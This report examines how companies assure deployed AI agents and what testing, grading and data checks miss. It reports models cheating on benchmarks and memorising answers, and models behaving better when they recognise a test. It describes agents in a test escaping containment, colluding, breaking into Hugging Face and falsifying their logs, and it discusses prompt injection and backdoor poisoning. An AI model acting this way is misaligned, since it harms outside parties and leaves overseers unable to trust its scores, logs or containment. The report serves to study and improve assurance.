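# Assurance methods for deployed AI agents and the risks each leaves uncovered

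## What it means to assure an AI agent

AI assurance means producing evidence that an AI system is fit for a stated use and judging whether that evidence is good enough. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) describes it in the *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* (2023) as measuring, evaluating and communicating whether a system meets relevant criteria. Those criteria may come from regulation, technical standards, ethical guidelines or the values of the organisation that uses the system.

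An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, reading the results and acting on them. A tool is any program the model can operate, such as a database query or a payment function. Assurance is more pressing for agents than for chatbots because a user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent's mistake, such as charging a customer's account in error, takes effect at once.

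Companies gather evidence about their AI agents by testing whether the agents complete their tasks and follow written rules, checking the data they rely on, trying hostile or unusual inputs, comparing how they treat different people, looking for explanations of their decisions, and monitoring them while they run. Each method leaves uncovered risks, which are ways an agent can fail in use that the method could not have revealed, however carefully someone applied it.

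### Deployments and runs

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) identifies three properties that make a system agentic for testing purposes. It keeps state from one step to the next, it acts on its surroundings through tools or by delegating, and its whole path matters, including when it asks for help and when it stops. A run is one complete path, with every message, tool call and result (called a "trajectory" in much of the literature). Mirto and colleagues write a run as a sequence of triples, one for each step, containing the state of the system and its surroundings, the action the agent chose, and metadata such as timestamps and tool versions. The metadata is easy to neglect, but without a timestamp nobody can later find out that the agent acted on an old record.

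Assuring an AI agent means assuring the whole deployment, not only the model. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) defines a deployment as the model, its prompt, the policy documents it follows, its tools, its permissions and its environment, which includes the people who use it. Changing any of these six parts may change the agent's runs, so it creates a new deployment. By this definition, the claim that "the model is safe" is incomplete because it leaves out the other five parts. Giving the same model a refund tool and a different prompt creates a new deployment that has not yet been tested.

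### Assurance and its neighbours

Evaluation, verification and validation are close in meaning to assurance, and people use the words loosely. Evaluation is measurement. An evaluator might find that an agent resolves 80% of customers' faults. Verification checks a system against a stated requirement, such as that the agent never restores a phone line whose contract has ended. Validation, in the usual software-engineering sense, checks whether a system that meets its requirements also serves its purpose, since an agent could satisfy every written rule and still leave customers without a working phone. Mirto and colleagues use "validation" more broadly, for nearly everything this report calls assurance.

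Audits and certificates mostly concern institutions. DSIT defines a compliance audit as a review of whether a company follows its own policies or outside rules, and certification as an independent body's attestation that a product, service, organisation or person has met objective standards. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) treats auditing as one specialism within a wider assurance profession, and separates certifying an assessor's procedures from accrediting the assessing firm as competent and impartial. A company may therefore truthfully hold a certificate that concerns its assessor's procedures and does not directly cover how its agent treats customers.

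Assurance draws on all of these to support a particular claim about a particular deployment. An earlier edition of the assurance vocabulary from ISO (2019), the international standards body, was built around the assurance case, a structured argument in which someone states a claim and supports it with reasoning and evidence. The current edition, from ISO (2025), expressly leaves out the vocabulary for assuring a service operated on an ongoing basis, which a deployed agent usually is. American usage is also changing. NIST, the US standards institute, has asked for comments on how a draft framework defines testing, evaluation, validation and verification. The comment period ran until 6 October 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

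### Why testing the parts is not enough

Engineers usually gain confidence in software by testing its parts, then testing how the parts work together, then repeating the tests after every change. Mirto and colleagues identify five ways the assumptions behind this practice do not fit agents.

They call one of these the determinacy mismatch. A conventional test should give the same result each time, but an agent can take different paths from the same starting point, because the model's output involves chance and a tool may be available in one run but not another. A single successful run shows that the agent can do the task. Testers need repeated runs to estimate how often it will succeed, and they must also decide how much variation is acceptable.

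The decomposition mismatch arises when an agent's parts are tested separately, because failures often occur in the interactions between planner, memory, tools and users, which tests of single parts don't cover. In *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) retell a case from Anthropic's research agent, in which a lead agent sends other agents to search and combines their findings. Users complained that it missed readily available information. The developers could not tell whether the cause was bad queries, poor choice of sources or failing tools until they added detailed recording of live runs.

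Testers are used to requirements that fix an output for each input. A requirement like "escalate appropriately" creates a specification mismatch because the right output depends on context and on what happened ten messages earlier. An environment mismatch arises because testers normally keep the environment fixed, with prepared data and stand-ins for outside services, while a deployed agent encounters changing records and people who reply in unexpected ways.

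Finally, conventional testing aims to establish correctness before release, but after release an agent's memory fills up, its tools change and so does the work around it. Ge and colleagues report that Anthropic's developers found an update could reach agents halfway through their work, so the developers ran the old and new versions side by side while gradually moving traffic to the new one.

Mirto and colleagues describe an invented medical case in which a patient reports a new symptom after surgery. The agent fetches laboratory results that are 105 minutes old, although the hospital's limit for medication decisions is 60 minutes. It classifies the symptom as routine discomfort, but would have classified it differently if the same message had been reworded. It then drafts advice on changing medication without alerting staff, records the episode as resolved, and files a low-priority follow-up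 that misses the shift handover. Every part could still pass its own tests, because the retrieval tool returns well-formed records, the classifier meets its accuracy target, and the message reads fluently. The case and its thresholds are made up, so they show that such a failure is possible but not how common it is.

Mirto and colleagues largely concede that little of this is new. Testers of distributed software have dealt with unpredictable behaviour for decades, and engineers of cars and industrial plant have always had to deal with changing environments. They regard three problems as specific to agents, or at least much worse in them: nobody can list the acceptable paths in advance, natural-language instructions act as contracts between components without any formal specification, and memory lets a deployment drift from its earlier behaviour. They still see a use for older methods, such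 as component tests for the stable parts and fault injection to show how an agent reacts when a tool fails. However many of these results are collected, they cannot support a claim about whole runs without further evidence.

### What researchers have studied

In the same study, Mirto and colleagues screened 4,767 records, kept 262 papers on these problems dated from January 2019 to March 2026, and assigned each a main subject. Of these, 105 are mainly about behaviour, meaning whether the agent's path is competent and consistent. Another 61 are about safety, 47 about groups of interacting agents, and 35 about evidence that regulators and other outsiders can review. Only 14 are mainly about validity over time, meaning whether a favourable result still holds after something changes. Of the 105 papers on behaviour, 97 contribute a benchmark or a similar scored evaluation. Most of the systems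 in the collection (175 of 262) ran in simulated environments, and 54 ran in real ones.

These figures are counts of papers, and Mirto and colleagues did not appraise the quality of the studies. They warn that the number of papers on a method does not show whether it is mature or weak. One reviewer did all the screening. A second reviewer independently labelled the 262 included papers, agreed on 226, and would have put only 10 under validity over time. Validity over time ranked last or tied for last in nearly all the alternative counts the team tried.

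The imbalance is also partly due to fashion. Validity over time is the subject of 7 of the 53 papers from before 2025 and 7 of the 209 since, so a little work on it has continued while agent benchmarks have become much more common. Ge and colleagues found a similar pattern in 355 papers on building agents. Testing was the largest category and controlled evaluations were common, but evidence from sustained operation was scarcer. The two surveys cover overlapping literature, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Still, a company deciding whether to trust an agent next year will probably find more guidance on measuring it today than on how long those measurements will remain valid.

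### The argument behind every method

Assurance methods differ a great deal in technique, but each contributes to an argument of the same form:

1. Someone applied the method and observed a favourable result.
2. The method measures the property in question (validity).
3. The tested cases resemble those the agent will meet in use (coverage).
4. The deployment has not changed since the test (persistence).
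5. The properties on the list are the ones that matter (completeness).
6. Therefore the deployed agent will behave acceptably.

The method supplies only the observation. The four premises that connect the observation to the conclusion need separate support, and any of them can be false even when the observation is accurate.

Validity failed in a recorded telecom run that Huang describes. The agent restored a line after reading that the line's contract had ended, and the benchmark scored the run as a success. Coverage is in doubt for the sales-agent benchmark *R2A-Sales* (2026), because its release checks confirm that its files and test items are consistent, but not that they represent real customers. For persistence, Mirto and colleagues describe a hypothetical rehabilitation-planning agent that becomes less reliable after the codes for therapy slots change. Completeness failed in another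 of Huang's recorded runs. The agent checked a customer's data usage as the rules required, found plenty of data left and sold the customer more anyway, which broke no rule on the list.

Testing on a larger and more varied set of cases can improve coverage but not completeness, because further runs scored against the same list of requirements will miss whatever the list omits. Huang states that people can discover missing requirements, but nothing certifies that none remain.

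If every change to an agent creates a new deployment, then editing one sentence of its prompt cuts it off from all its earlier evidence. Huang accepts something close to this, allowing a result to carry over to another deployment only with a separate argument for the transfer. This rule is expensive for a company that edits its prompt weekly. Many edits are surely harmless, but nobody can tell which ones by looking at them. Mirto and colleagues suggest setting conditions for when evidence expires. The company decides in advance which changes invalidate which claims, what warning signs count, and how much it must then retest. This seems more workable, though the company still has the difficult task of predicting which changes matter.

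### Four types of claim

Favourable results also differ in strength. Huang sorts them into four types.

An exact claim covers every run the deployment can produce, under stated assumptions. For example, suppose a gate, a check that can refuse a tool call before it takes effect, blocks every request to restore a line whose record shows that the contract has ended. Then no run will restore such a line, provided that every request goes through the gate and the gate checks the current record.

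A claim about a named test set is more modest. Huang's version is that the requirement applied in at least some minimum number of the runs and that none of the runs broke it. The minimum is needed because an agent automatically passes a rule about overdue bills if no test customer has an overdue bill.

A bound on risk is a claim that, with confidence 1 − δ, the probability of a breach is at most ε for a named distribution of cases. In the simplest case, n independent runs produce no breach. If the true breach rate is ε, the chance of this is (1 − ε)ⁿ, and setting it equal to δ gives ε = 1 − δ^(1/n). With 300 clean runs and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the bound is about 1%. This result depends heavily on the runs being independent. If the 300 runs were 75 tasks attempted four times each, the cautious choice is n = 75, which raises the bound to about 3.9%. Huang makes this kind of correction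 by counting tasks instead of attempts.

Every other result is descriptive, meaning that it reports what someone observed, such as how many runs an alarm flagged after its designers had set the threshold using those same runs. A descriptive result can help investigators decide where to look, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the next run.

The four types of claim depend on the premises in different ways. An exact claim does not need coverage, because it already applies to every run, but it depends heavily on persistence, because its assumptions have to stay true. A bound on risk includes coverage, but holds only if the tested cases come from the named distribution. A clean test set gives no figure for risk in use unless someone argues that its cases generalise. None of the four types helps with completeness. For example, a proof that the agent never restores an ended line does not cover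 what the agent might sell.

### A constructed example: the telecom support agent

The methods are easier to compare on one case, so this report uses a fictional agent with invented results. The agent handles 10,000 customer conversations a day for a mobile phone company, so a breach rate of 1% would mean about 100 breaches a day. The company rents the model from an outside developer and writes the prompt and a policy document itself. The agent has four tools, and its rules are a simplified version of those Huang used to examine real telecom benchmark runs.

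| Action | What the tool permits | What the policy document requires |
|---|---|---|
| Read an account | Any account, by phone number | Confirm the customer's identity first |
| Restore a suspended line | Any suspended line | Read the line's record first; never restore a line whose contract has ended |
| Sell a data top-up | Up to 2 GB, charged to the account | Check data usage and state the price first |
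| Hand the customer to staff | At any time, with a written summary | Try to solve the problem first |

The agent cannot give refunds, change a price plan or cancel a contract. The gap between the middle and right-hand columns matters, because inside it only the model's own conduct keeps the agent to the policy. There are at least five ways it could do harm:

1. Wrongful restoration: it restores a line whose contract has ended, leaving the customer using a service without an agreement.
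2. Needless sale: it charges for a top-up when the customer has plenty of data left.
3. Disclosure: it gives account details to someone other than the account holder. One route is prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in material the agent reads, here the notes field of an account.
4. False reassurance: it tells a customer that a fault is fixed when it is not, and closes the conversation instead of calling in staff.
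5. Unequal treatment: it handles the same problem differently depending on a customer's name or style of writing, offering one person a repair and another a sale.

These harms leave different traces. A wrongful restoration shows up in the log as a tool call that the policy forbids. False reassurance takes only a sentence and may leave nothing unusual in the log. Unequal treatment may appear only when someone compares several conversations. The needless sale does not break the policy as written, which requires the agent to check usage before selling but sets no condition on what the check must find.

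## Testing tasks and rules before deployment

Before release, developers usually give an agent practice tasks and score its behavior. The scores are easy to collect, but they support a claim about the deployed agent only if the grading is correct and the agent would behave the same way in deployment.

### Building an agent test

The tester begins with a task, which consists of a starting situation, a request and a definition of success. For a telecom agent, the situation might be a line suspended over an unpaid bill, and success might mean that the customer has paid and the line works again. The tester then builds an environment for the agent to act in, typically a copy of the company's tools connected to a database of invented accounts, so a mistaken charge costs nobody any money. Another language model usually plays the customer. It follows a script of what the customer knows and wants,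 and gives the facts only when the agent asks for them.

For each run, the tester resets the environment, lets the agent work until it finishes or reaches a step limit, and saves the log. The tester usually repeats each task several times (robustness testing covers how consistent the agent is across repeats). A grader then scores the log or the final state of the environment.

Coding tests don't need the simulated customer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the best-known coding test, SWE-bench Verified, works. Each task comes from a real problem that programmers reported and later fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the agent cannot see. One set fails on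 the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while the other passes on the old code and should still pass after the change. The agent succeeds only if every test passes.

### What different graders can see

An outcome check scores a run by its final state. Examples are SWE-bench's hidden tests and a program that compares the telecom database after a conversation with the database that a correct run would leave. Such checks take few resources to run and let the agent choose its own route, which matters when nobody can list the acceptable routes in advance. But they don't detect whether the route was acceptable. Anthropic had to correct the scores of its model Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of hard web-search questions, because some correct answers came from unintended solutions. An improved detector found 3 more of these in one configuration, and marking them wrong lowered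 the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a version with several agents, it found 11. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those questions, and 8 of the 11 answers were still correct. The corrections are tiny, but the reruns show that agents that took a shortcut could often have reached the correct answer without it.

A rule check searches the whole log for breaches of written rules. For every request to restore a line, it might check whether the agent had already read the line's record and compare the contract's end date with the date of the run. It needs three possible results (kept, broken, did not apply) so that the tester can count the runs in which the rule applied. A check like this catches the wrongful restoration that Huang found in a run with a passing outcome score. It can find a breach only if someone has written down the rule and the breach leaves a trace in the log. A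 misleading sentence to a customer, for example, is hard to express as a rule about tool calls.

For judgements about language, testers often use another model as the grader, with written instructions on what to look for. The grader makes mistakes too, so people need to check a sample of its verdicts. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* compares AI agents with experienced software engineers on a related job, reviewing test tasks rather than grading runs. The two groups separately reviewed the same suspect tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. The agents' review, in which a researcher made the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. They differed most over tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, against 4.1% in the agents' review. If the engineers were right, the agents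 were poor at noticing what a test had left out, which would be a serious weakness in a grader.

The table applies the three kinds of grader to the five harms that the constructed telecom agent could do.

| Harm | Outcome check | Rule check | Grading by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful restoration | Only if the tester's correct final state leaves the line suspended | Yes, from the contract date in the log | Yes, if the grader has the policy |
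| Needless sale | Only if the correct final state includes no charge | No, because no rule forbids it | Only if the instructions raise the question |
| Disclosure | No, because the database stays the same | In part: it finds accounts opened before an identity check | Yes, if the grader knows who the customer is |
| False reassurance | Yes, if the environment records that the fault persists | No | Only if the grader knows that the fault persists |
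| Unequal treatment | Not from a single run | Not from a single run | Not from a single run |

### How much a clean result proves

When a rule check finds no breach in n independent runs, the bound on risk described earlier puts the breach rate, with 95% confidence, at no more than

ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε when ε is small.

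| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the breach rate | Breaches not excluded in 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | about 9,500 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | about 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | about 10 |

The telecom agent would handle 100,000 conversations in ten days. Three hundred clean test runs don't rule out a breach rate of about 1%, which would produce about 1,000 breaches in that time. This is an upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower, but the clean runs can't show whether it is one in a thousand or one in a million. If one of the 300 runs has a breach, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

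Some serious failures are too rare for a small test set to catch reliably. Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found that its models had reached the systems of real organisations in three incidents across 141,006 runs, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* (2026) reports. At that rate, about one incident per 47,000 runs, a set of 300 runs would show no incidents more than 99% of the time. A tester would need about 141,000 runs without an incident to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower.

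Even that calculation assumes that every run carried the same risk, which is probably false. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* (2026), Irregular, a company that runs such tests, traced the incidents its customers had disclosed to one underlying fault in one test scenario. If Anthropic's three incidents were among them, the runs in that scenario carried nearly all of the risk, and no number of runs in other scenarios would have revealed the fault.

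Repeated runs of one task are dependent in the same way. Four attempts share the same account, the same complaint and the same trap, if there is one. An agent that mishandles a particular kind of contract may do so on all four attempts, and an agent that never meets that kind of contract will look clean on all four. A common approximation for the number of independent runs that a set is worth is

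n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of attempts at each task and ρ runs from 0, when the attempts are unrelated, to 1, when they always turn out alike. With 75 tasks and four attempts at each, ρ = 0.5 makes the 300 runs worth 120, and the bound becomes 2.5%. Huang's practice of counting tasks amounts to assuming ρ = 1. A tester with a perfectly clean set has little choice but to do the same, because no result varied and so nothing in the set helps to estimate ρ.

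The bound also fails if the developers correct the prompt after each breach and rerun the same tasks until no breaches remain. This fits the agent to those tasks, so the developers need new ones to test how it handles other cases.

### When the grader is wrong

All of this depends on the grader identifying failures correctly. OpenAI's two audits of coding benchmarks in 2026 show how hard that is to ensure, even with plenty of expert help.

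SWE-bench Verified was already a corrected version of SWE-bench. To create it in 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three engineers on each task, and kept 500. The new audit covered 138 of these, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test, for example, required a function called get_annotation, a name that appeared nowhere in the task description, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

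The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, so it represents about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI also chose tasks that a strong model tended to fail, which helps find tests that reject correct work but is a poor way to find tests that accept bad work.

Another error pushed scores up. The benchmark's problems and solutions are public, and every frontier model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of these, the test required a parameter that the task never mentioned, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. The two errors do not cancel out, because a test that requires an unstated name favors models that have memorized the name over models that rely only on programming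 ability.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, on which the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too, using an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. After the reviews by agents and engineers, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 10% of the benchmark. Tests that check too little can account for some of these passes but, by the engineers' count, not all of them, so some models must have guessed or remembered what a faulty test required.

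People can also disagree about what should count as success even when the grader records the result accurately. METR (2026), which tests frontier models, had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

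METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours). Counting the same runs as successes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. That interval is so wide because several of the long tasks that matter most then have no data. The test suite already had few long tasks, with only five of its 228 meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* (2026).

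METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Counting cheats as failures makes sense for a company deciding whether to deploy an agent, since it wants work done by permitted means. But it may underestimate the model's capabilities, because a model that cheated might have been able to complete the task without cheating, as Anthropic's reruns of BrowseComp showed. METR also believes that the rate of cheating depends on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, so another tester could get different results from the same model.

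### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Developers call this evaluation awareness, and in 2026 they regularly reported on it in system cards, the documents that accompany new models.

The simplest measure is to read the model's written reasoning and count how often it mentions being tested. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports significantly more such mentions than in its earlier models. The count misses awareness the model does not put into words, and for Mythos 5, a more capable model, Anthropic describes rates of awareness as significant and "not always verbalized". Different measures can also disagree. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, notes that written mentions had increased since Opus 4.7, while results from Petri, an automated auditing tool, indicated the opposite.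 Anthropic believed the Petri result was wrong. Comparing rates between developers would be unwise without a settled measure.

A model that recognises tests doesn't necessarily behave differently in them. To check this in Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic inhibited the internal representations linked to awareness of being tested and reran its behavioural audits. According to a result that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), the model became modestly more willing to follow harmful system prompts and to assist misuse, with limited effects on other evaluations. The model may be somewhat less careful in real use than in tests. Alternatively, wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how it spots misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. It was also incomplete, because the intervention reduced written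 mentions of testing more than it reduced unwritten awareness.

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra show the limits of a clean score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. In what OpenAI calls a honeypot test, the company placed an extra answer within reach in the software surrounding some very hard tasks, and Astra never tried to take it. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* (2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the cases. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a clarification that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

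Clean runs give a weaker bound on an agent's breach rate if the agent behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises a share r of the tests, never breaks a rule in those, and has a breach rate of ε otherwise. The breach rate across the tests is then only (1 − r)ε, so n clean runs bound ε at about 3/((1 − r)n). For 300 clean runs, the bound is 2% if the agent recognises half of the tests and 10% if it recognises nine in ten. This assumes that recognition is unrelated to how tempting a case is, which is probably optimistic. The value of r is also unknown, because agents sometimes recognise a test without writing that they have.

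For Opus 4.8, Anthropic responded by adding evidence from an internal pilot and from test environments that it believed the model could not distinguish from real use. This seems better than trying to correct the numbers afterwards, although the belief that the model can't tell the difference also needs evidence. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was so easy to detect. But it argues that if later models misbehave much less in tests, a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot determine whether they have improved or have learned to avoid detection.

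### When a test causes harm

In July 2026, a test run by OpenAI seriously harmed Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. In the test, called ExploitGym, agents must find and use weaknesses in software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they left each other messages in a shared service for installing software, then used a flaw in that service to get online. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

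Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. Many of these agents had unintentionally impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

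Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they believed the grader would also check how they had obtained the answer, so they attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the grader worked rather than to find answers. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The grader's weak outcome check did not prevent the harm either, because the agents acted on what they believed about the grader.

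The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found that they succeeded, on a small scale, in parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated. Rule checks and model graders both depend on an accurate log, so a tester needs a record of tool calls that the agent cannot alter.

A monitoring tool gave OpenAI some warning on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. The alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company's monitoring was inadequate. She adds that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how much the instructions contributed.

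The agents in the test ran in a different deployment from the one customers use. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with production ChatGPT's software and system prompt. That reduction offers customers some reassurance, but it did not protect Hugging Face, because the version under test already had tools, credentials and a route to the internet. A test environment with real connections is also a deployment and needs its own assurance.

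Other tests have reached outsiders because of misconfiguration. In one that Irregular ran for OpenAI, the instructions wrongly stated that the model had no internet access. An invented target's name matched a real domain, and the model broke into the real site, treating it as part of the exercise, according to SC Media. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026) counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. The count is informal and comes from the co-founder of a firm that sells security services, but even a much lower figure would mean that the problem extends beyond one company.

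Governments responded with guidance. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), from the Australian government's cyber security website, covers tests with reduced safeguards and tests in which agents can execute code or have tools, credentials or network access. It advises testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its access, keep permissions narrow, issue short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. This is sound advice, given that OpenAI had deliberately removed some safeguards and Irregular's instructions were false. In the United States, three agencies published ten voluntary practices in October. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* (2026) reports that these include keeping a strict list of permitted network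 connections and, before restarting agents, checking that monitors and shutdown mechanisms work.

Containment makes testing safer but weakens the evidence. An agent with no internet access and only invented accounts works in conditions less like those it will meet in use, and it may recognise the test more easily. The loss is small for a support agent with four tools, because a realistic copy of the database is easy to make. The trade-off is much harder for testers of agents that browse the web or administer computers.

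### Constructed example: testing the telecom agent

The phone company writes 300 different tasks and runs each once, using invented accounts and a model that plays the customer. The agent passes the outcome check in 279 runs.

The rule against restoring a line after its contract has ended applies in only 40 of the 300 runs, and the agent follows it in all 40. The 95% upper bound on the violation rate in such cases is therefore 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or 7.2%, whereas 300 such runs without a violation would give a bound of 1%. If 200 of the 10,000 daily conversations concern lines whose contracts have ended, the test results are consistent with up to about 14 wrongful restorations a day.

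A model grader reads the agent's closing messages from 300 runs and flags 6 runs for false reassurance. Staff confirm 4 of them. They also read 60 of the other 294 runs, chosen at random, and find 1 that the grader missed, which suggests about 5 missed runs in all. The company's best estimate is then 9 cases in 300, or 3%, though the estimate of 5 missed runs is based on a single run.

In the tasks the staff wrote, every customer who asked for a top-up had no data left, so no run could have ended in a needless sale.

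## Data validation

Data validation means checking data against stated requirements before a system relies on it. Test data needs this check too. Comparing the phone company's invented customers with real ones would have shown that real customers also ask for top-ups when they have plenty of mobile data left. A deployed agent depends on far more data than its test tasks, and the company that deploys it can inspect only some of it.

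### Who can inspect what

An agent depends on four kinds of data. Training data is the text the model learned from in pretraining (the long initial stage, mostly on public web text) and fine-tuning (shorter training on chosen examples). Retrieved documents are texts the agent looks up during a run, such as a price list. Stored memory is the notes the agent keeps from earlier runs. Tool data includes each tool's description, which the model reads to decide when to use the tool, and the results the tool returns.

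| Data | Who can inspect it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model's developer; a deployer only for fine-tuning examples it supplied | Before training |
| Retrieved documents | The deployer, if it owns the collection; nobody in advance, if the agent searches the web | When a document enters the collection, and again at retrieval |
| Stored memory | The deployer, within the limits of customers' privacy | When the agent writes a note and when it reads one |
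| Tool descriptions and results | The deployer and the tool's supplier | Descriptions before release and after each change; results only during the run |

A company that rents its model usually has to trust the training data without checking it. It has much more control over the other three kinds of data, but they can change every day even when the model doesn't.

### The usual checks

Format and range rules are the simplest form of data validation. A program checks that a date field holds a date and that a price is above zero. It can do this for every record with very little computation, but it would miss a contract end date that is wrong by a year, because that is still a valid date.

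A search for duplicates finds texts that get extra weight in training because they are repeated. In a document collection, it can find an old copy of a policy stored beside the new one, where the agent may retrieve either. A related fault is test contamination, where test tasks also appear in the training data, as happened with the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Developers can check for it by searching the training data for long passages that match the test tasks, but deployers can't run that search, so they do better to write new tasks and keep them private.

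Provenance is the record of where an item came from and who has changed it since. With this record, a company can withdraw everything that came from a compromised source, but data from a trusted source can still be wrong. Representativeness checks compare the data with the people and cases the agent will encounter, because gaps in the data can hide poor performance and lead to unequal treatment.

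Drift is a change in the data over time. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of cases in each category with the share that the company expected:

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e),

where e is the expected share, a is the actual share, and the sum runs over the categories. Suppose the company tested its agent on a mix of 50% faults, 30% bills and 20% top-ups, and customers now send 30%, 30% and 40%.

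| Request | Expected share | Actual share | (a − e) ln(a/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 50% | 30% | 0.102 |
| Bill | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Top-up | 20% | 40% | 0.139 |
| Total | | | 0.241 |

The factors a − e and ln(a/e) always have the same sign, so no term can be negative and a rise in one category cannot cancel a fall in another. Banks use the index to monitor credit scoring, and conventionally treat a value below 0.1 as stable and a value above 0.25 as a major shift. By that convention, this change is just short of major, although top-up requests have doubled.

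The convention also doesn't adjust for sample size. When nothing has changed, chance produces an average PSI of about (k − 1)/n for n requests in k categories. With three categories, that is 0.02 for 100 requests and 0.0002 for 10,000, so a company with 10,000 requests a day can detect real shifts with a PSI far below 0.1.

Such a shift can matter even if the agent behaves as before. If it mishandles 1% of faults and bills but 4% of top-ups, the new mix raises the number of mishandled conversations from 160 to 220 a day, so the average failure rate from the original test no longer applies.

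Now suppose the mix stays at 50/30/20, but someone enters the wrong top-up price in the price document. Every actual share equals its expected share, so each term is 0 × ln 1 and the PSI is 0. All 2,000 customers a day who ask for a top-up may hear the wrong price. A drift statistic can detect changes only in the quantities it measures, so the PSI misses this error, but comparing the document with the billing system would catch it at once.

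### How few documents can poison a model

Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change a model's behaviour. Often the attacker wants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. Earlier studies of pretraining assumed an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. If so, large models would be hard to poison, because they train on so much text.

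Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, and also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount.

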